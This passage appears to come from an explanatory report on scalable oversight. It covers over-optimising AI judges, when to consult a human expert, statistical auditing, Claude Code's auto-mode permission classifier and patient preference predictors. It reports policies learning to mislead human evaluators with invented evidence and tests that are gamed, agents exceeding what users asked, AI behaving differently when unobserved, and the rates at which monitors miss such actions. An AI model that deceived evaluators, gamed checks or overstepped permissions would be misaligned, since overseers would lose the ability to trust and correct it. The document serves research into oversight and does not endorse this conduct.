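The group could also update the judge as the agents' plans change. Gao and colleagues calculated that replacing the judge k times over a run would add βd log k to the gain, if α and β stayed the same and the distances from each stage could be summed. They didn't test this, and by their calculation replacing the judge would not reduce the effect of ordinary noise.

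Ye and Benton (2026) tested a cycle of this kind in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, published in May 2026. They start from the research lead's problem, in which an expert can judge outputs well but can't judge enough of them. In the version that updates the judge's prompt, the cycle has four steps:

1. The expert grades a sample of the policy's current outputs, writing a detailed critique and then giving a score out of 100.
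2. The developers use this feedback to update the judge.
3. They train the policy against the judge for 50 steps.
4. The expert grades about 100 new outputs. If the average score hasn't dropped by more than a standard deviation, training continues. Otherwise the developers go back to step 1.

The regular checks are important because Ye and Benton found over-optimisation hard to reverse. They also couldn't schedule the stops in advance, since the turning point varied a lot between runs.

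In the first of the two tasks, the model Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words. In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for AI alignment research and wrote a plan for the best first experiment that a researcher could finish in about a week. The proposals came from two research training programmes, with about 300 for training and 60 for testing. A score of 50 meant a plan that a median alignment researcher might write, and 100 meant a plan from a world-class researcher. The second task is very close to the research lead's job.

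However, AI models took the place of human experts, with Claude Opus 4.1 grading the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 grading the plans. The judge started as a copy of the policy, so it was much weaker than the experts. Opus 4.1's scores for the same story varied, with a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points.

Ye and Benton also trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 graded outputs. This raised the expert's average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. They compared every cheaper method with it by the share of the performance gap that the method recovered:

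(score reached − starting score) / (score after direct training − starting score)

| Method | Stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated judge, given the expert's grading instructions | 8% | 39% |
| Improving the policy's prompt, without training the policy | 0% | 25% |
| Updating the judge's prompt | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning the judge, less data | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
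| Fine-tuning the judge, more data | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

A recovery of 100% means doing as well as direct training, not producing perfect plans. Direct training eventually made the outputs repetitive, so Ye and Benton had to choose a stopping point by hand, and every percentage in the table depends on that choice.

The judge's starting point matters a lot. On plans, the untreated judge recovered 39% of the gap without learning anything from the expert's grades, slightly more than with an updated prompt. Ye and Benton suggest that more capable models benefit less from explicit instructions about how to grade. The untreated judge may also have done well because Haiku and Opus come from the same developer and could share some tastes. A human expert's standards might be further from the judge's.

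### What the judge learned from

To update the prompt, the expert model compared ten of its own gradings with the judge's and wrote a rubric that explained the differences. Ye and Benton generated 10 or 20 candidate prompts, tested which ones made the judge agree most with the expert, and combined the top three. On stories, nearly all the improvement came from the first update. The judge still agreed with the expert to some extent when using later rubrics, but the policy quickly over-optimised against them.

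Pasting a few of the expert's gradings into one shared prompt mostly failed. Giving each story topic its own examples recovered about 35%, but the same approach didn't help with plans. Choosing examples on which the judge was inconsistent, or disagreed most with the expert, worked no better than choosing them at random.

Fine-tuning worked better because the judge learned to reproduce the expert's whole critique and not just the score. To check this, Ye and Benton trained another story judge on the scores alone, with as much data as their largest fine-tuning run. Each update brought this judge back into agreement with the expert, but the policy over-optimised against it within 200 steps, and the agreement broke down as training continued. A critique probably helps because it explains why a story is bad. A low score could be due to the ending, the dialogue or the clichés, and a judge that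 attributes it to the wrong one can still fit the scores it was trained on.

The judge also learned as much from critiques alone as from critiques and scores together. This could help the research lead, who may find it easier to describe what is wrong with a plan than to decide whether it deserves a score of 62 or 66.

The cycle itself also mattered. Ye and Benton took judges from different stages of the story experiment and trained a new policy from scratch against each one. All the judges agreed with the expert about equally well on the original policy's stories. But the new policy recovered the whole gap only when its judge had learned from stories written later in training, under pressure to score highly, and not just from ordinary stories.

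Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, explain why ordinary examples aren't enough. They study simulators, which predict what will happen when an agent acts, and mention reward hacking as a related problem. A simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still be wrong about one event that an agent can learn to bring about repeatedly. They therefore train the simulator to minimise the largest error that any policy could exploit:

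min over simulators M̂ of max over policies π of |V_π(M) − V_π(M̂)|

V_π(M) is policy π's real performance, and V_π(M̂) is its performance in the simulator. In control tasks, the method reduced prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the situations that mattered most. The research lead could do the equivalent by spending some of her grading time on plans that agents wrote specifically to get high forecasts.

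### How far the savings go

Ye and Benton's method needed far fewer expert gradings than direct training, but still a lot for one person. The less demanding fine-tuning run on plans started with 3,000 gradings and used another 1,500 for each update. At 40 plans a week, the research lead would need 75 weeks to grade the first batch and about 38 weeks for each update, and her standards might change in that time.

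Prompt updates require less grading from her, but she would still have to grade 960 plans to compare the candidate prompts as Ye and Benton did, which would take 24 weeks. They used most of their expert samples to choose between prompts and check for over-optimisation rather than to teach the judge. The group could reduce her grading by testing fewer prompts, at the risk of picking a worse one.

Unlike Opus, a human expert would also get tired, and might write three lines where the model writes a full report. Since the written critiques were so valuable in this study, short ones might lose much of the advantage. Ye and Benton acknowledge that a model is a simplified stand-in for a real expert. They tested only two tasks and two sets of models, and ran each method with one or two random seeds, even though runs with the same data could turn out quite differently. Luck could explain the difference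 between 35% and 39% on plans, but not the gap between 8% and 80% on stories.

### Will the next step help?

It would save the expert a lot of work if developers could tell in advance whether training against a judge will raise the expert's scores. Ye and Benton derive a simple estimate. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the policy gives output y to prompt x. The judge's advantage, A_pr(x, y), is its score for y minus its average score for the policy's outputs to the same prompt. They assume that a small training step changes each output's probability in proportion to its advantage:

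Δπ(y|x) ≈ η × π(y|x) × A_pr(x, y)

where η is the size of the step. The expert's average reward, J_exp, is the sum of the expert's rewards for all the outputs, each multiplied by its probability, and then averaged over the prompts. When the probabilities change, it therefore changes by

ΔJ_exp = E_x[Σ Δπ(y|x) × R_exp(x, y)] ≈ η × E[R_exp × A_pr]

Suppose the agents are equally likely to write any of three plans. The judge's advantages for them are +10, 0 and −10, and the lead would grade them 70, 50 and 60. The average product of advantage and grade is (700 + 0 − 600)/3, or about 33. With η = 0.01, the plans' probabilities move from a third each to 36.7%, 33.3% and 30%, and the average grade she would give rises from 60 to 60.33.

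The advantages average zero for each prompt, so adding the same amount to all the expert's scores for a prompt doesn't change the estimate. If the judge and the expert tend to agree about which outputs for a prompt are better, the estimate is positive and the expert's reward should rise.

In practice, Ye and Benton found that the estimate was usually too optimistic and often predicted an improvement while the expert's scores were falling. One reason is that it covers only the next training step. In the best-of-n example, flawed plans start as 1% of the total, and the forecasts have a strong positive correlation with the lead's grades. Training makes the flawed plans more common. If the sound plans stay the same, the correlation falls to zero once flawed plans reach about 11% of the total, and any further step in the judge's direction lowers the lead's average grade. In Ye and Benton's runs,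 the agreement between judge and expert also fell during training, faster with judges that were easier to over-optimise against.

The estimate also assumes that training can adjust each output's probability separately. Real training changes parameters that all outputs share, so rewarding one story can make a worse one more likely. Ye and Benton suspect another cause: scores can collapse much faster than they rise. A policy may suddenly start producing incoherent, invented or extremely long text.

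They still recommend measuring agreement, mainly to choose between judges built the same way. A clean measurement takes about 1,000 expert grades, or 25 weeks of the lead's time.

In October 2026, Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) published a more refined forecast in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*. It uses a set of items that several people have rated, such as 300 outputs, to estimate how much human ratings would improve if developers selected from a larger pool with a given judge. With K again for the KL divergence, the forecast is

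gain ≈ A√K + BK

A depends on the correlation between the judge's scores and people's ratings. B corrects for what happens as selection starts to concentrate on the highest scores, and a negative B means the gain is levelling off. The formula has the same form as Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula, but here the coefficients come from ratings collected before any optimisation.

In tests on summaries, translations and stories, the forecast was more accurate with B than without it. But Choi and colleagues claim only that this works for gentle optimisation, and they tested it up to a KL divergence of 0.10. Even choosing the better of two outputs produces a divergence of about 0.19.

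The best-of-n example shows why they are cautious. In it, A is about 14.3 and B about −3.2. For the best of eight plans, the formula predicts a gain of 11.8 points, and the actual gain is 11.7. For the best of 100, it predicts a gain of 15.5 points, but the lead's average grade falls by 17.8. The formula can't predict this drop because the flawed plans are too rare in the original sample to affect A or B much.

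Training was also less effective than the theory suggests. When Choi and colleagues trained a model instead of selecting from a fixed pool, the gain was about half of what ideal selection would have achieved at the same KL divergence. They measured this gain with a frozen reward model, not with human judgements.

### Selection and prompts can exploit a judge too

A group can over-optimise against a judge's scores without ever training its agents. Wahi compares three ways of using those scores: changing a model's weights, selecting among its outputs, and rewriting its prompt or stored instructions. The comparison uses mathematics, an invented numerical example and published results, and includes no new experiments on language models.

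The number of outputs to choose from limits how far selection can move the policy, whereas training the weights has no such limit unless developers impose one. Wahi argues that distance alone doesn't determine which method is safer. If the judge overrates something the policy already does fairly often, a small change is enough to exploit that error, while a large change may be harmless if the judge stays accurate in that direction.

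Prompts are easy to read, compare and undo, but it is hard to tell from reading one how it will change a model's behaviour. Wahi describes a production system in which an automatic prompt revision raised the share of explanations that a judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had the model use the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the model's precision in identifying defects, which was its actual job, didn't change.

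The research lead's agents could pick up the same habit from a shared instruction file. If somebody keeps adding whatever advice raised last week's forecasts, the plans may soon be full of her favourite phrases about controls without having better controls. A line in that file would affect every later plan, whereas a lucky choice from a batch affects only one plan.

### When the real person is fooled as well

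In the cycle of training and retraining, the expert's verdict is the goal, which is a problem if the policy learns to produce work that the expert overrates. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained policies against stand-ins for human judgement, then had people evaluate the results.

In the first task, the policy read a long story, chose one of two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, the policy wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could write and run their own tests. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers for the first task and 10 engineering and computer science students for the second, and paid them more for correct verdicts.

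For the story questions, Wen and colleagues used two judges, one fitted to human evaluations of similar arguments and one fitted to general chatbot preferences. For programming, they rewarded the policy if its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem, because a pilot study had found that people mostly wrote a few simple tests. This crude rule imitated the evaluators well. Its correlation with their verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two evaluators.

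| Task and judge | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, judge fitted to the task | +6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Story questions, general judge | +9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The policies' answers were barely more correct than before. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They accepted wrong answers 65.1% of the time, up from 41.0%. The policies had learned to invent evidence or cherry-pick it from the stories, and to write programs that passed simple tests but were harder to read.

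In Ye and Benton's experiments, the expert's scores fell when the policy over-optimised, so checking with the expert revealed the problem. Here the real people's approval rose with the judge's score, because the false evidence fooled them too, as the thief's screen fooled the vault's owner. A developer who asked them would have concluded that training was going well. Retraining the judge on their verdicts would have taught it to accept the same false evidence, and using the people themselves as the judge would also have rewarded that evidence.

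Researchers disagree about how large this effect is in normal training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the original study's code and found that the policy had seen only the beginning of each story. According to GPT-4o, this wasn't enough to work out the answer in about 88% of cases. The judge hadn't seen the story at all, so it couldn't check the answer. Under these conditions, the policy could learn little except how to sound convincing.

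They repeated the experiment with the general judge, but gave both the policy and the judge the whole story, used a newer policy model and had it reason before answering. The policy's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the score the judge gave it rose too. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, the policy learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its score rose. So the original result depended on details of the setup, but it isn't clear whether the newer model or the new prompts caused the change.

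Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately limited the judge's information, because people short of time can't check a long text either, and that many training systems cut texts short. The reply is partly convincing, since overseers often judge work without seeing everything relevant. But a setup in which the policy never receives the story is less realistic.

The critique is weaker for programming. Chandna and colleagues found that about a third of the programming problem descriptions had also been cut short, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They didn't repeat the human evaluation, and they accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people. The size of the effect on story questions is therefore doubtful, but the programming result is still moderately good evidence.

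The research lead is less likely to be misled than evaluators who have three minutes, because she spends half an hour on a plan and could check the agents' logs. But if agents learn to write plans that she overrates anyway, her grades and the forecasts will rise together. The group would find out only from evidence that doesn't depend on her opinion, such as whether other people can reproduce the results of experiments she graded highly.

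## When to ask the real person

If agents learn to fool the lead, her grades won't reveal it. Her group can still catch ordinary errors in the forecasts by asking her, but she can grade only 40 of the 2,000 plans each week, so they have to choose which ones.

### The price of a question

It makes sense to ask her when relying on the forecast has a higher expected cost than her time:

p × L > c

Here p is the chance that the forecast is wrong in a way that would change what the group does, L is the loss from that error, and c is the cost of asking. If the group runs every plan with a grade above 60, a forecast of 85 that should have been 75 doesn't change what the group does.

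Grading a plan takes her half an hour. Suppose running a bad small experiment wastes computing time worth two hours of her work. The group should then ask her only if the chance that the forecast is wrong is above 25%. If a bad large experiment wastes the equivalent of 50 hours, the threshold is 1%. If a plan could leak customers' medical details, the loss might be equivalent to 5,000 hours, which lowers the threshold to one in 10,000.

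If more than 40 plans pass this test, she won't have time to read them all at half an hour each, so the group should rank them by p × L and give her the plans at the top. For example, a large experiment with a 10% chance of a wrong forecast might have an expected loss of 5 hours, compared with 0.8 hours for a small one with a 40% chance. She should read the large one first, even though its forecast is more likely to be right.

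The plans at the top of this list won't necessarily teach the predictor the most. Ye and Benton's judge, for example, learned no more from cases where it disagreed with the expert than from randomly chosen ones.

The group also shouldn't let the agents decide when to ask. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested coding agents on ambiguous instructions for managing software systems and found that they barely responded to how much damage an action could do. How often they asked depended partly on the harness, the program that connects a model to its tools. The same model asked the user a question in 31.8% of runs with one harness and 10.5% with another.

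### Calibration and abstention

To use this rule, the group needs a reliable estimate of p. A predictor is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, the person should agree with 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence. A calibrated predictor can leave a question to the person when its confidence is below a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces mistakes but means asking the person more often.

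In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a predictor of this kind. People decided which personal data an imagined AI assistant could share with other tools, such as a passport number for a travel booking. For each person, a language model received some of their past decisions, a few facts about them and suggestions based on people who had made similar choices. The test covered 7,563 decisions by 181 people.

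The model matched the user's decision 85.1% of the time when it answered every request. Restricting it to requests where its confidence was high enough raised accuracy to 94.4%, but it answered only 25.9% of requests, which would have left the rest to the user.

The 85.1% is less impressive than it looks. Users agreed to share the data in 69% of cases, so a model that always predicted "share" would have been right that often. Without any of the user's past decisions, the model scored slightly worse, at 66.9%. Decisions from one to four earlier queries raised this to 77.7%. Wu and colleagues also counted only answers of "always" or "never", which left out cases where people were less sure. The model allowed 15.2% of the requests that users would have refused, which is the more serious kind of mistake.

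An AI system's confidence can also help show whether it or a person is more likely to be right. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had an AI system check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. They ran the system 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and measured confidence as the share of valid runs that gave that verdict. The system judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for the majority verdict of several paid human raters. But on the 280 sentences where the system's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time and the humans 71.3%. Using the human verdicts for just those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

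The improvement is small, only about 30 more correct verdicts. Jain and colleagues were also trying to predict the truth, which a machine can do better than a person. The research lead's group is trying to predict her considered answer, and she is the authority on that, apart from the noise in her grades. The group's threshold therefore depends on how harmful mistakes are and how valuable her time is, not on whether she is a better judge than the model.

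What the person sees with a difficult case also affects their accuracy. In the same study, individual raters correctly judged 69.3% of the low-confidence sentences unaided, and 73.3% when they saw the AI system's search results and selected evidence. When they also saw its reasoning and verdicts, they did worse than unaided raters on the sentences the system had got wrong. In a later round with more practised raters, the evidence no longer helped, and showing them everything, including the system's confidence, made them less accurate. So the group might give the lead an agent's logs along with its plan, but it should still hide the forecast until she has graded the plan.

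### Confident mistakes outside the domain

A predictor can be calibrated on average and still be consistently wrong about one kind of case. Suppose it gives verdicts on 1,000 plans, each with 95% confidence, and the lead agrees with 950 of the verdicts. Ten of the plans use customers' personal data, and the predictor is wrong about all ten. If a fifth of next month's plans use such data, only about 77% of its verdicts will be right, although its confidence will still be 95%.

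If nothing in the record shows that privacy matters to the lead, as with the plan to train a model on support emails, the predictor's confidence won't reveal the problem. Running the predictor 50 times may not help either, because every run can miss the same consideration.

A similar problem occurred on a small scale with one user in the study by Wu and colleagues, who was generally willing to share data for travel, health and smart home devices but tended to refuse for finance, shopping and social uses. The model was right about this user only 49% of the time, probably because it applied what it had learned from the first group of uses to the second.

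The group therefore needs reasons to ask the lead that don't depend on the predictor's confidence, such as a rule that the lead sees every plan that uses personal data. Random audits can catch problems that no rule covers, if those problems are common enough.

### What 40 audits can show

Suppose the lead audits 40 plans, chosen at random from those the predictor has already graded, and finds no serious disagreement. For example, she might find no plan that the predictor would approve and she would reject. If the true rate of serious disagreement is p, the chance of finding none in 40 audits is (1 − p)^40. This chance falls to 5% when

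p = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 0.072

So even after a week in which she found no serious disagreements, the 95% upper limit on their rate is about 7%, or roughly 140 of the week's 2,000 plans. If she had found one, the limit would be about 11%.

| Random audits with no serious disagreement | Weeks of her grading time | 95% upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | half a week | 13.9% |
| 40 | 1 | 7.2% |
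| 160 | 4 | 1.9% |
| 299 | 7.5 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 75 | 0.1% |

A good approximation is 3 divided by the number of audits. Combining audits from several weeks works only if the error rate stays about the same. Over 75 weeks, the lead's standards, the agents and the predictor would probably all change, so the early audits would be weak evidence about the current forecasts. Random audits therefore can't show that a very rare kind of mistake is rare enough. If such a mistake would do serious harm, the group needs a rule that sends the lead every plan where it could happen.

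Random audits also use time that she could spend on the riskiest plans. If she divides her 40 gradings equally between random and risky plans, only the 20 random ones count in this calculation, and the limit after a perfect week rises to about 14%. She chose the other 20 because they looked risky, so their error rate can't be used to estimate the rate for the rest.

### Correcting the average

A small number of audits can be more useful for estimating an average. Suppose the group has updated its agents and wants to know what average grade the lead would give this week's plans. The average forecast is 71, but on the 40 plans she audits, her grades average 6 points below the forecasts.

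Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine these two kinds of information. They take the average forecast for all the plans and add the average error found in the audits:

71 + (−6) = 65

Most of the uncertainty comes from the audits. If the errors have a standard deviation of 12, the 95% confidence interval is about

65 ± 1.96 × 12 / √40 = 65 ± 3.7

The full formula also allows for chance variation in the forecasts, but with about 2,000 forecasts this adds about a tenth of a point. If the group ignored the forecasts and used only her 40 real grades, which have a standard deviation of 20, the interval would be ±6.2. To narrow it to ±3.7 without the forecasts, she would need to grade about 111 plans in total, which would take another 36 hours.

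The method works with any predictor. The basic version assumes that the audited plans and the others come from the same distribution, as they do when the group picks the audits at random. If the lead audited only the shortest plans, the predictor's average error on those plans might not apply to the rest.

Bad forecasts can make the estimate less precise. If their errors had a standard deviation of 25, the interval would be ±7.7, wider than with her grades alone. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by adjusting how much the estimate relies on the forecasts, so that it relies mostly on the real grades when the forecasts are poor.

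The group also can't measure the predictor's errors on the grades that trained it. The predictor fits those grades more closely than new ones, so its errors will look too small. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, avoid this by training several predictors, each on a different part of the data, and measuring each one's errors on grades it wasn't trained on. This gave more precise estimates than splitting the grades once into a training set and an audit set.

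Treating the forecasts as real grades would be a worse mistake. Two thousand real grades with a standard deviation of 20 would give an interval of ±0.9, which around an average of 71 would look very precise but miss 65 by a wide margin. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that researchers who plan studies this way will collect too few real labels. For an interval of ±2, the lead's group would need about 140 audits, or three and a half weeks of her grading.

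The correction subtracts 6 from every forecast, so it improves the average but doesn't change the ranking of the plans. Suppose two plans both have a forecast of 71, and the lead would give one 41 and the other 89. The corrected forecast of 65 matches their average grade but is 24 points off for each plan. The group can use the corrected average to help judge whether the new agents write better plans, but not to choose which of those plans to run.

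### Would a predicted committee still have to meet?

A post by Bridgers, Jain and colleagues about their work on combining human and AI judgements led to a debate about whether people would always have to be consulted. The researchers argued that human values keep changing, and that an AI is unlikely to work out what people want in completely new situations without asking them. They also thought that humans are, by definition, more accurate than AI on questions about human preferences.

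A commenter objected that predicting a person's judgements with AI works for easy questions but not hard ones. People give different answers in different contexts, and sometimes disagree with their own answers when asked about them. The commenter also expected AI to become good enough to predict how people would behave in new situations.

The authors replied that something can be a human value only if humans hold it, so people have to confirm at some point that an AI's behaviour is acceptable. They said they hadn't meant that people are always good at stating their values, and they suggested improving people's answers with expert judgement, careful deliberation and help from AI.

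The commenter doubted that this would be enough, because people's conclusions can depend on what they have read or how someone presents an argument. The commenter thought it would be better to learn a notion of human values that allows for such inconsistency. The commenter also argued that a committee reviewing an AI's proposals is a physical system, so a sufficiently good AI could predict its verdict and use that as the feedback. If the prediction is accurate, the committee doesn't need to meet. Relying on the prediction might even be safer, because real people can be manipulated.

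It is unclear how anyone would know that the predictions were accurate without some human input to check them. If the predictions passed the check, people could give less input, but they would still need to watch for changes in their own values and drift in the system. An AI could also behave differently once it was no longer being tested.

The two positions are close, because the commenter's conclusion depends on the prediction being accurate and the authors are asking for evidence that it is. The committee could provide that evidence by meeting about a random sample of proposals instead of all of them. If it met 300 times and never disagreed with the prediction, the rate of disagreement would probably be below 1%. That might be good enough for routine proposals, but not for one that could be catastrophic. The result would also be less reassuring if the AI could tell which proposals the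 committee was going to check, which is why the counterfactual loop chooses them at random.

The argument about manipulation is weaker. If a misleading proposal would fool the committee, an accurate AI will predict that the committee approves it. Prediction can protect against pressure from outside the proposal, such as lobbying, but only if the AI predicts what the members would have decided without it.

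### Classifiers that answer permission requests

Developers of coding agents already have to decide how often to interrupt a person. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), users approved 93% of these requests and over time stopped paying close attention to them. In auto mode, a second model called a classifier reviews the agent's actions in the user's place. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its paid plans.

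The agent can read files and edit them within the project without the classifier's approval. Anthropic explains that for most other actions, the classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is set to err towards blocking. If it blocks an action, it checks the action again with more reasoning. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to step in.

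The classifier applies rules that are mostly the same for everyone and does not forecast what a particular user would click. Users can specify which services they trust, what to block and what to allow. The classifier also judges whether the user's messages in the current session authorise the action. By default, it treats anything the agent decides on its own as unauthorised.

In Anthropic's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had done more than the user wanted. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request) hasn't necessarily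 agreed to it overwriting the project's history.

Predicting the user's click could be much worse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous request among ordinary ones. Only 13.6% refused it, whereas the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. A perfect predictor of the testers' quick answers would have approved about 86% of the dangerous commands, though most testers would presumably have refused on reflection.

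Asking more often also made the answers worse. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They would also have been little use as a backup to the classifier, since they refused six of the 116 dangerous commands that it allowed.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects. But real users of Claude Code now approve 97% of permission requests, which also suggests that many of them click without thinking. They pay more attention to bigger decisions, and reject 39% of Claude's plans. People may therefore be better overseers when they review fewer, larger decisions. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

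OpenAI has a similar feature for its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that approves or denies actions that would take Codex outside its sandbox, the restricted environment where it normally works.

*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to predicting one user. It presents a research prototype of a coding agent that learns from a developer's approvals and refusals. The agent scores each proposed action using 13 features, including the size of the change, how much it could affect and how often the developer has refused similar actions. Depending on the score, it goes ahead, goes ahead but mentions the action in a summary, or asks the developer. The developer's fixed rules take priority over the score.

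Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on only 11 file changes, with invented histories for a cautious developer and a permissive one. A language model judged when each developer should have been asked. For the cautious developer, Hedwig asked six times, including all four times that it should have. Claude Code, given the same preferences as written rules, asked only two of those four times. For the permissive developer, Hedwig asked four times when it didn't need to ask at all.

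Real approvals could mislead a system like this. In the test, an approval rate of 90% or more counted as a sign that the developer wanted fewer interruptions. The average Claude Code user would easily meet that threshold. Even if such users do want fewer questions, the system might be wrong to infer that they would stand by everything they approved.

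## Whether a predicted approval counts as approval

A developer who approves 97% of an agent's requests without much thought has at least approved them. If a system forecasts the approval and never asks, it isn't clear that anyone has approved anything, however accurate the forecast is. The argument that this doesn't matter has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The purpose of human oversight is to stop bad actions.
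2. An accurate forecast of an overseer's verdicts stops as many bad actions as the overseer would.
3. So an accurate forecast is as good as the overseer.

Most of the known problems with predictors count against the second premise, because forecasts go wrong in cases where the person's own verdict wouldn't. Even if the forecasts are accurate enough, the conclusion still depends on the first premise, which is true of only some oversight. The research lead grades plans so that her group runs the best experiments, and nobody has reason to complain if she never reads a plan that the predictor grades as she would have. Other approvals have purposes besides reaching the right verdict.

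### Consent, accountability and changing one's mind

A surgeon who is 99% sure that an awake patient would agree to an operation still has to ask her. Her agreement gives the surgeon permission, whereas a forecast is only evidence of what she would say. If he operates without asking, he wrongs her even if she would have agreed. The same is true of smaller matters. If an AI assistant shares someone's passport number because it correctly predicted that they would agree, they can reasonably object that the decision wasn't the assistant's to make.

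People can also consent in advance. The lead could tell her agents to run any plan with a forecast above 80 that needs less than ten hours of computing. Those plans would have her authority because she actually gave the instruction, and the forecast would only determine which plans it covered. For her consent to mean much, she would need to know roughly how often the predictor is wrong and be able to withdraw the instruction. The instruction would be weak support for a plan she had never imagined, such as training a model on customers' medical details. She also can't consent on the customers' behalf.

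A predicted approval can also leave it unclear who is accountable. If an experiment leaks those details, somebody has to put things right and explain why the experiment went ahead. A manager who approved the plan can give her reasons. If a predictor forecast her approval, she can truthfully say that she never saw the plan, while the developers can say, perhaps also truthfully, that the predictor reproduced her judgement. The group can avoid this problem by deciding beforehand who answers for the predictor's decisions, as a manager answers for her staff. That person would need the power to inspect those decisions and stop the predictor.

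*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care in unpredictable ways. No person or predictor can anticipate such changes, but a patient who is able to answer can report them. Some people change their minds only because somebody asks. A very good predictor might forecast even this, but a system that relied on the forecast would be acting on an opinion the person has never held.

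### When nobody can ask the patient

Doctors sometimes need a decision from a patient who can't make one. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann et al., 2024) describes a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want artificial feeding to continue.

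In many countries, relatives who decide for a patient have to make a substituted judgement, meaning the decision the patient would have made. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this into the factual question of what the patient would have chosen and the moral claim that doctors should act on the answer. A predictor can help only with the factual question.

Relatives often get that question wrong. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* cites a systematic review that found errors in about a third of cases. Earp and colleagues describe relatives as only slightly better than chance when it isn't clear which treatment is medically best. Many relatives also find the responsibility distressing.

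The philosopher Annette Rid and the bioethicist David Wendler proposed a statistical alternative in 2014. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, they wanted researchers to survey large numbers of people about imaginary medical situations. An algorithm could then forecast a patient's choice from the answers of people similar to her in age, religion, education and other traits. Critics replied that this treats the patient as a typical member of several groups, and that even a correct forecast would come from facts about other people and have no connection to her own reasons.

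Earp and colleagues designed their personalised version, the P4, to answer this criticism. It would be a language model fine-tuned on material such as the patient's emails, medical records, past treatment decisions and answers to questionnaires. It would predict which treatment she would want, how she would want others to make the decision, and how strongly she would feel about each.

The second forecast is included because patients may care about how the decision is made as well as the result. Some would hate software reading their social media posts to work out whether they want to live. Others would want their family to decide, even if their family chose wrongly, although this may be a minority view. Earp and colleagues cite research in which only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to family involvement after learning that relatives often don't know what patients want. Their main safeguard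 is to make the P4 voluntary. A patient who agreed to it while she was well would have actually consented to the method, though not to the treatment.

### Tests of patient predictors

In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025) used survey data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a study of ageing to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic details, another used information likely to be in a medical record, and a third also used information about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best reached 70.6%.

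This is promising, because doctors would normally ask partners. But how good 70.6% is depends on how often always guessing the majority's answer would have been right. The participants were also answering a hypothetical question and might have chosen differently in hospital.

The evidence for language models is more mixed. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave several models 20 examples of a person's choices about which patient should receive a kidney, then tested them on the same person's other choices. The examples made little or no difference. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 choices was right 82% of the time, or 76% when indecision was a possible answer, so the choices contained plenty of information that the prompted language models failed to use. This doesn't rule out the P4, which would involve fine-tuning, but it is a reason not to rely on pasting a patient's record into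 a chatbot.

A project page from the National University of Singapore reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early P4 prototype. The system is also designed to help users think through their decisions by showing which values lie behind its recommendations. If participants saw a recommendation before giving their own answer, it could have caused some of the agreement.

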